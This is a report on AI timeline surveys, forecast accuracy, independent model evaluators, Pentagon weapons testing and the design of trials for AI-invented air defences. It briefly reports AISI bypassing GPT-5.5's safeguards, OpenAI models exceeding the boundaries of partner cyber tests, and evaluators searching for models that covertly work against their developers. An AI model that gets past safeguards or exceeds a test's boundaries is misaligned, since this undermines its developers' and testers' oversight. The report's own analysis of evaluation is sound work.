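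Cyber gives less reason to expect lasting dominance. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the leading ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. A weakness also stops being useful to an attacker once the defender repairs it. A state with the best agents might therefore have many short advantages over its rivals, and would have to keep finding new weaknesses faster than they could repair the old ones.

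## Surveys and forecasts by experts

AISI's prediction about Zero Energy was wrong even though it concerned only a single test, which is a reason for caution about much broader forecasts. Three recent surveys give 2032, 2042 and 2050 as the year by which there is an even chance of roughly human-level AI. The 2032 date comes from the survey most relevant to military claims, which the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, published in September 2026.

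### The people IST asked

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited national security practitioners and experts through professional networks and participants' suggestions. They sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the survey, which took 30 to 50 minutes and paid $150. They answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 16 of them in interviews. Among respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, typically for about ten years. Nearly half of those had worked at the Pentagon.

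More than 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and more specialised in technology (55%) than in defence (35%). The sample therefore represents security professionals interested in AI better than it represents officers or weapons engineers in general. The 239 people who were invited but didn't complete the survey may also think differently. If only 40% of them expected human-level AI by 2032, the share among all 350 invited would be 47%, not the 63% that IST reports.

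The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that supported the survey, was also IST's partner in the project. IST states that its supporters don't determine its conclusions, and the partnership doesn't show that the answers are biased. But a survey about AI risk probably attracts people who worry about it, as IST acknowledges. IST also acknowledges that all the respondents were based in the United States. Everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favoured options near the top. People in interviews may have given more conventional answers.

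### Dates for AGI-like and ASI-like systems

IST defined an "AGI-like" (artificial general intelligence) system as future AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and an "ASI-like" (artificial superintelligence) system as one that significantly surpasses humans in all domains. The definitions don't specify which humans to compare the system with, how much it may cost, or how to test it.

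Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an AGI-like system. The median 50% date was 2032. The 50% date was 2032 or earlier for 63% of respondents, and 2035 or earlier for 80%. These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities that such a system will exist by those years. A respondent whose 50% date was 2032 thought the system was equally likely to arrive after that year.

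The median date for the transition to ASI-like systems was 2038, and the median gap between a person's two dates was five years. (This can differ from the gap between the two median dates, which was six years.) Twenty respondents said the transition would never happen. Another 17 gave AGI dates in an impossible order, such as a 90% date earlier than the 50% date. IST kept their central dates and dropped the other two. Nearly one respondent in six made this kind of mistake, so some probably found it hard to express their beliefs as probabilities.

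Amodei's "powerful AI" would outdo Nobel winners, so it is closer to IST's ASI-like system than to its AGI-like one. His forecast is therefore better compared with the 2038 date for the ASI-like system, which is about a decade later than he expects powerful AI if current trends hold.

### Answers about military technology

IST asked which national security functions could benefit most from AI. Cybersecurity and defence capabilities came first (78%), followed by intelligence analysis and early warning (73%) and scientific and military innovation (34%). When respondents divided 100 points of funding among six combinations of AI with another technology, they gave 22 to software and cybersecurity. Biotechnology, quantum technology, robotics, sensors and autonomous weapons each got close to the 17 or so points that an even split would give.

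These answers suggest that most of the group expects AI to improve existing work more than to produce new weapons. But someone could expect new weapons and still see a larger benefit in cyber defence, so the answers don't show that respondents think invention is unlikely. Among the military risks, respondents gave the third-highest average score to the possibility that an adversary's AI would degrade American superiority, behind decisions moving too fast for human commanders and lethal systems acting without human approval. When IST asked how AI would change conflict, the most common answer was "unsure" (32%).

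Only 42 people answered the optional cyber questions. Of these, 92% thought agents could already discover software vulnerabilities on their own, faster than experts. Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities was rated a critical risk by 52%, and novel attack techniques by 23%. In their written comments, most expected AI to make attacks faster, more numerous and easier to carry out, rather than to invent wholly new ones. Mauro, one of the survey's organisers, notes in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it closed just before the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face. It also closed before AISI reported that agents attacking Zero Energy had built their own tools, so the same people might answer differently now.

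The nuclear questions also had 42 respondents, and 76% of them expected AI to affect nuclear deterrence or strategic stability. They mainly feared accidents. When ranking risks to nuclear weapons systems, 62% put erroneous or ambiguous AI recommendations in their top three, and the same share chose people trusting the software too much under time pressure. The ranking concerned AI inside those systems, so it has little bearing on Pimpale's scenario, in which AI helps one side find and destroy the other's forces.

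Respondents wrote that mostly people, data and bureaucracy limit adoption. The most common theme was a shortage of staff who understand AI. Others complained that military data sit in separate systems that can't communicate. Respondents blamed slow procurement in about a quarter of the answers on constraints. One argued, "Whichever military has the highest learning rate will outperform others", even if its AI is slightly worse.

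This may be the most reliable part of the survey, because many of the respondents have dealt with government procurement and were describing it rather than forecasting. Their answers agree with what Richard Danzig and others told Pruet and colleagues in interviews. They are evidence that the fourth of the five steps, building and fielding a design, will be slow in the United States, but they don't show whether China has the same difficulties.

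### Why other surveys give later dates

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people whose past predictions were unusually accurate) and members of the public. Its definition of AGI is much more demanding than IST's. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

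According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that for the fourth round, from December 2024, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. The respondents gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042.

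| Survey | When people answered | What has to happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| IST | April to July 2026 | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical work, within a cost limit, and most panellists agree | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
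| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 |

The last two rows are the best evidence of how much the wording matters. Researchers in the same survey predicted that machines would be able to do every occupation 56 years after they could do every task. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 56-year gap is about three times the 18-year gap between IST and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. The survey's organisers don't know why it is so large, and AI Impacts noted the same pattern in earlier rounds.

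The Forecasting Research Institute's question is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which makes the expert date earlier and so doesn't help to explain the gap with IST. Experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with half of that chance falling by 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens around 2057 if we draw a straight line between the experts' 2050 and 2065 figures. This date is approximate because it combines median answers that may come from different people. Without the condition, the gap with IST is about 25 years.

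The two surveys overlapped, so their timing explains almost none of the gap either, which leaves the definitions and the choice of respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put identical questions to three groups. Asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours, superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. The choice of respondents can evidently move a date by several years, but the stricter definition probably accounts for most of the gap, given the 56-year effect of wording in the AI Impacts survey. Nobody has put both definitions to the same group, which would be an easy way to show how much of the gap each explains.

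The date of the survey matters more when we compare IST with AI Impacts. The AI Impacts estimate moved five years earlier between October 2023 and December 2024. If it had kept moving at that pace until May 2026, it would be about 2036, which would remove around six of the ten years between the two surveys' estimates. This extrapolation assumes a fast pace, since the estimate moved by only two years between 2016 and 2022.

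The gap between the AI Impacts and Forecasting Research Institute forecasts is harder to explain. AI Impacts' date is eight years earlier, even though its milestone includes physical tasks, which should make it harder to reach, and it ran its survey more than a year before the Institute did, when people generally expected slower progress. One reason may be that the Forecasting Research Institute's question also requires most of the panel to agree that AGI exists, which could happen years after the technology arrives. The samples also differ. Only 63 of the 277 experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) were computer scientists, and the rest were economists, people in industry and think-tank staff.

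Sampling can bias these dates in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. But Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journal it sampled. Researchers at these companies may expect faster progress, as seems true of the majority of Anthropic staff who forecast a Nobel-level discovery by 2027.

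Some researchers think AGI has already arrived under a looser definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which 22.3% said AGI exists. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. A media poll this small is weak evidence about researchers in general, but it is another reason to check the definitions before comparing AGI dates.

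### How earlier forecasts turned out

Experts have repeatedly underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made and discussed predictions (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

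A model nearly reached the panel's 2026 forecast for METR's time horizons before the survey closed. When the survey opened, the best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours at an 80% success rate, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert in a 2025 wave of the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof about a year after those experts answered. That is consistent with the forecast, which rated such a result more likely than not. But a 60% chance spread evenly over 15 years is only about 6% a year, so most of the experts were probably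 surprised by how soon it happened.

Any one of these results could be bad luck, because an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. A run of misses in the same direction is harder to explain that way. The most striking misses also get the most attention, so a fair score would have to include every question. Even so, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, written by the panel's organisers, concludes that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

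Forecasters have sometimes moved their dates later and then earlier again. AI Impacts' 2016 survey put the automation of all occupations about 120 years away, or around 2136. The date moved to 2164 in the 2022 survey, then to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will automate AI research, moved its dates a few years later in late 2025. It has since moved them earlier again, most recently by a small amount (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

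Over a longer period, some of the apparent change in forecasts is a return to earlier dates. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an older poll whose median respondent saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts' first survey gave 2061, and its latest gives 2042. This shows that a decade of AI research has done little to settle the date, though it doesn't prove that the earliest respondents were right, because the polls asked different people different questions.

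Experts who underestimated benchmark scores may not be underestimating progress on new weapons, which need factories and test ranges as well as better models. We also don't yet know whether forecasts for AGI or economy-wide changes are too slow, because nobody can score them until much later.

### What opinions can establish

Surveys are good evidence of what informed people believe and how much they disagree. On the Millennium Prize question, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance and a quarter gave 30% or less. Across the panel's questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty, so a great deal of doubt would remain even if the experts agreed. They also found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

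Mueller's argument about preventive attacks implies that officials' expectations affect the risk of war whether or not they are correct. In IST's survey, 54% of respondents thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7% thought AI would reduce it.

A survey can't establish that an AI system has an ability. In IST's cyber group, 92% said agents could find vulnerabilities on their own. Tests and real attacks have shown that they were right, but many of the respondents had probably read about the same tests, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. In 2022, forecasters gave low odds that AI would reach gold-medal level in mathematics, but it has since done so.

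Survey results also become more dramatic as people repeat them. At the launch event, Tkeshelashvili said that respondents were "very confident that AI will operate outside of human control within ten years", but their median estimate of that probability was 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly misdescribed results in its own report. It had asked panellists what share of the panel would later say that each of three scenarios best described AI in 2030, then presented the answers as probabilities. The two are very different. If every panellist expects exactly 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, they all think that the majority will almost certainly not choose it. A comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that it corrected the wording after critics pointed out the problem.

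### Whether anyone asked about AI-invented weapons

None of the reported results from these surveys gives a probability or date for AI inventing a new kind of weapon. IST's question about scientific and military innovation comes closest, but it was about where AI would be most useful, not what AI would discover. IST also asked whether AI increases the risk that somebody will develop biological weapons. A third of those who answered said it already does and 37% said it will within two or three years, but only 25 people took that part of the survey. Helping someone make a known type of weapon is also different from inventing a new one.

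An MIT-led study asked 272 experts about the risk of catastrophic harm from AI, which is only indirect evidence about whether AI will invent new military technology. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk in three rounds in late 2025, seeing one another's reasoning between rounds, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* gives their estimate of a 21% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from cyberattacks and the development of AI-enabled weapons. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The estimate would therefore include a sufficiently damaging cyberattack that used familiar methods, but not a revolutionary submarine sensor that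 nobody had used in a war.

A more useful question would be whether, by 2035, any armed force will field a sensor or weapon based on a physical effect that an AI agent was the first to propose. Forecasters could give a probability and update it as new evidence arrived. Scoring their forecasts would be difficult, because a government with such a device would probably keep secret both the effect and the agent's part in finding it.

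## Independent checks and the design of a decisive test

Few people are well placed to score forecasts about AI-invented weapons, because doing so requires seeing secret evidence and understanding both the models and the weapons. The groups with the best access to AI models don't test weapons, and the Pentagon's independent weapons testers have lost about half their staff.

### Who can examine the models

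AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models for their governments. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* names both as testing partners and credits their work with concrete improvements to OpenAI's systems. AISI found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not run the tests it needed to verify the final version.

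METR has had some of the deepest access to a company's own records. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal test scores and its computing and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

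Employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Their answers could be honest, but anyone who relied on them alone would greatly overestimate how fast the models were improving, because people can do their own tasks much faster while the company waits for something else.

METR's access also showed that Anthropic was less certain than it had sounded in public. In August, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic called it plausible that the speed-up was more than twofold, although it thought its central estimate of just under twofold was more likely too high than too low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed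 that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

### What the embedded evaluators can see

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise for OpenAI. Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risk, and METR can publicly object to the redactions. Anthropic's other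 evaluators have much less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical risks, needs approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

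One of the four, Apollo Research, has six people working at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Zvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but can't do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

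According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will look for models that covertly work against their developers, Goodfire will analyse models during training, METR will examine alignment and monitoring, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. None of the four plans to compare agents with weapons engineers. Evaluators who already know the unreleased models would be well placed to help with such a comparison, but they would need to work with weapons specialists.

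### The Pentagon's testers

The specialists exist, but there are fewer of them than before. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to judge independently whether major weapons work. According to Defense News' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025), the director must approve test plans and report results for any programme that costs more than $525 million to develop, in 2020 dollars, or $3 billion to buy. The army, navy and air force also have their own test teams.

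In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink from 94 people to 46 (Defense News, *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader*, 2025). He called the functions he was cutting redundant and expected to save $300 million a year. Anonymous sources told Defense News that the office's decision to oversee the Golden Dome missile shield had finally provoked the cuts.

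The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later examined the effects. It found that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and then recovered to 45, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though some had finished testing or been cancelled. In February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route to fielding. Its staff reported gaps in their expertise in electronic warfare, which relies heavily on software. The GAO warned that weapons might reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify any case of this.

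A second GAO report examines the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI. The office had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan were still incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

These audits support the national security practitioners in IST's survey, who said the government lacks dedicated, independent capacity for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the official process for showing that a system meets its requirements. In the foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that the Pentagon's early military AI failed where data were messiest, testing was weakest and the stakes were highest. An air-defence program that agents developed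 on clean simulated data could easily fail in the same way.

### SciFy

Testing every surprising claim on a test range would be far too expensive, so DARPA is trying to automate a first check. Its Scientific Feasibility programme, SciFy, builds tools that estimate whether a claimed technology is possible. Scientific American's *DARPA’s AI is built to call BS on wild weapons claims* gives an example of why the Pentagon wants them. In late 2022, Chinese researchers claimed that existing, fairly basic quantum computers could in theory break widely used encryption. The claim caused alarm, though some experts doubted it.

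DARPA's *Scientific Feasibility (SciFy)* (2024) describes a test in which a tool breaks a technical claim into parts that it can check separately. The tool tests each part against published research, data, physical principles or a simulation. Then it checks whether the parts would work together and scores the whole claim from −2 to 2. For example, a claim about self-repairing armour might fail because the proposed material would be liquid on a hot day.

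The Georgia Tech Research Institute's version, FARSCAPE, divides a claim among as many as 16 agents. A main agent then rechecks the evidence and reconciles contradictions while a human analyst supervises, according to the institute's *Assessing Scientific Claims* (2026). The final report includes the reasoning, the sources and any questions the system couldn't resolve.

DARPA measures how well the tools agree with human specialists in three fields: materials science, AI and quantum computing. Its measure is a version of kappa, which removes the agreement that two sides would reach by chance:

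kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

DARPA's goals for kappa rise from 0.4 in the first field to 0.8 in the third. If the tool and the specialists would agree on 20% of claims by chance, a kappa of 0.4 means they agree on 52%, and 0.8 means they agree on 84%. DARPA uses a weighted version of kappa, which treats a small disagreement as less serious than a complete one.

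In the first round, the teams had 48 hours to assess more than 200 problems in materials science. Every team reached "moderate" agreement with the specialists, which was DARPA's goal. Clayton Kerce, who leads the work on FARSCAPE, recalled that specialists changed their assessments 19% of the time after seeing the AI's analysis, but DARPA had yet to compile official figures. Some specialists may have noticed a real mistake and others may have given in to a persuasive argument, and it is hard to tell which without building the technology.

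SciFy treats specialists' opinion as the right answer, which seriously limits its use for judging inventions. A tool that perfectly matched Rutherford's opinion in 1933 would have rejected atomic power. SciFy's published sources may also leave out a secret result that makes a strange claim feasible. SciFy is therefore more useful for deciding which claims deserve an expensive trial than for replacing the trial.

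### Designing the contest

Suppose a defence ministry wants to test the claim that agents can invent a better air-defence method. It could ask for a way to protect an airfield that stops more small drones than the best method now in service, at the same cost, in rain and under jamming. Before anyone starts, the ministry should write down how it will measure success and how large an improvement it requires, and give a copy to an outside body. Otherwise a team whose method stops no more drones could claim success because its equipment is lighter.

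The problems should use recordings made after the models finished training, and the test should run on computers with no internet connection. The organisation that sets the problems shouldn't compete. DARPA has the same rule for SciFy, where the contractor that runs the evaluation can't also build one of the tools.

The test should include three kinds of team: agents alone, experts alone, and experts with agents. Comparing the first two would show whether agents can beat experts. Randomly assigning experts to work with or without agents would show how much the agents help them. The experts should include some of the best air-defence engineers, with access to methods their government keeps secret, since beating typical engineers wouldn't support the claim about Nobel-level geniuses.

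Every team should have the same simulator, deadline and budget. If the ministry equalised only the deadline, the agents' side could run thousands of copies of the agents at enormous expense. The ministry should also publish the models' versions, tools and computing budget, so that others know what it tested.

One contest would prove little, because agents that were only as good as the experts would still win it half the time. Five independent wins in a row would be much harder to explain by luck, because equally good agents would manage that only about 3% of the time.

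Somebody outside the teams should rewrite all the designs in the same format so that the judges can't tell who produced them. After scoring, the judges should guess which designs came from agents. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding has failed. The judges also need to compare each design with existing methods, including secret ones, to check that it is new.

The organisers should register every attempt before it begins and report them all, including those that a team abandons. If agents produce one good design and 400 bad ones, the ministry needs to know the total cost of getting the good one, including the cost of the failures.

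### How many trials are enough

The best designs would then go to a test range, alongside the method already in service. A separate team of pilots and engineers would attack them with drones. The team would have its own budget and earn a reward for each drone that got through. It should be free to change its routes, decoys and jamming after each round, because a real opponent would do the same.

If a system's true reliability is R and the trials are independent, its chance of succeeding in all n trials is Rⁿ. A system that is 90% reliable has a 5.2% chance of 28 straight successes and a 4.7% chance of 29. The ministry therefore needs 29 straight successes to show at least 90% reliability with 95% confidence. The table gives the requirement for other levels and for a rule that allows one failure.

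| Reliability to show with 95% confidence | Trials if no failure is allowed | Trials if one failure is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The ministry has to choose the rule before the first trial. If it planned 29 trials but was willing to extend the test to 46 after one failure, a system that was only 90% reliable would have about a 7% chance of passing, not 5%.

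Even a system that is 95% reliable has only a 23% chance of succeeding 29 times in a row, so a single failure doesn't show that a system's reliability is below 90%. The ministry might therefore prefer a longer test that allows a few failures.

These numbers apply only to the conditions of the trials. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings tested. He was talking about AI models, but weapons have the same problem. To show 90% reliability in clear weather and in rain, with and without jamming, the ministry would need 29 successes in each of four settings, or 116 in all. If the attackers then found a new tactic, the ministry would have to start a new count for that tactic.

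A new air-defence method can be better than the old one without being 90% reliable, but comparing the two can take many more trials. If the old method stops 60% of drones and the new one stops 70%, the ministry would need about 350 attacking drones against each method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the new method stops 90%, about 30 against each would be enough. The claims about military dominance imply very large improvements, so testing them would take fewer trials than testing a contractor's claim of a modest one.

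### Secrecy, payment and publication

A ministry that ran this test might not publish the result. In 2026, DOT&E removed its public reports from its website. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That fear is reasonable because models are good at piecing together facts from scattered posts. But withholding such reports would also keep voters from learning that their government had bought a faulty weapon.

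Secrecy can make agents look better or worse to the public than they are. Suppose ten secret projects use agents to design sensors and one succeeds. If the government announces the success and hides the failures, agents look perfectly reliable. If it hides the success and somebody leaks two of the failures, agents look useless.

Judges with security clearances could publish the test plan, the number of attempts and the result without describing the method. METR does something similar at Anthropic. It can disclose that a redaction affects its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But even a bare announcement of success might encourage rivals, as a rumour may have encouraged OpenAI before its Navier–Stokes proof.

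Outsiders who hold secrets also become targets. METR disclosed in its list of updates that attackers stole one of its keys to public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. A weapons laboratory would want much stronger protection than a small non-profit usually has.

Developers have commercial reasons to influence what evaluators publish. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a post in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's study of the company's research speed but acknowledged that they make METR's work harder to check.

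Evaluators may also be less independent if the developer pays them. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic wants evaluators that don't depend on it financially. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for evaluation, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one customer, but it would still have a reason to avoid offending a partner. In the air-defence test, the developer should supply the models, and the ministry should choose and pay the judges.

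*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw, because early publication would help attackers, but it makes much less sense for a finding that agents failed to beat a team of engineers.

Publishing the test could be more dangerous than publishing the result. Agents improve quickly when software can score their attempts, so a public air-defence simulator would let anyone's agents practise on it. An attacker could use it to search for drones that get through. The ministry should therefore keep the simulator and recordings private, which would also keep them out of the next models' training data.

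Running a test carries risks too. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of cyber tests at two outside partners. Such tests sometimes use models with lowered safeguards, because refusals would otherwise keep testers from measuring what a model can do.

### Acting before proof, or waiting for it

The main argument for acting early is that proof might come too late. A rival would hide a breakthrough, and a navy can't replace its submarines in a year or two. A government can justify a cheap precaution even if it thinks a breakthrough is unlikely. Suppose the precaution costs $1 billion and would halve a loss of $50 billion. It is worth buying if the chance of the breakthrough is above 4%, because 4% of the $25 billion saved is $1 billion. The American agencies urging a move to stronger encryption can make this argument without showing that an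 AI has broken any encryption.

Hegseth applies similar reasoning to weapons. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. He argues that troops are in more danger from equipment that arrives too late than from equipment with some faults. This can be right during a war, when troops may have to choose between a half-tested drone interceptor and none.

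The argument for waiting is strongest when a mistake would be damaging or impossible to reverse. A government that cancelled its submarines because of a hypothetical sensor would weaken its own deterrent, and one that attacked a rival's data centres to prevent a breakthrough might start a war over a threat that didn't exist. A government known to react to any claim with a 4% chance of being true would be easy to manipulate, because a rival could make it waste billions by announcing inventions that don't exist. Better feasibility checks would make such bluffs harder.

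Buying a new air-defence system in large numbers falls between these cases. The ministry could fund the research and reserve factory space early, but wait for the range trials before ordering thousands of units. At ten trials a week, the 116 trials in four settings would take about 12 weeks. In peacetime, that is a short delay for equipment that may be in service for decades.
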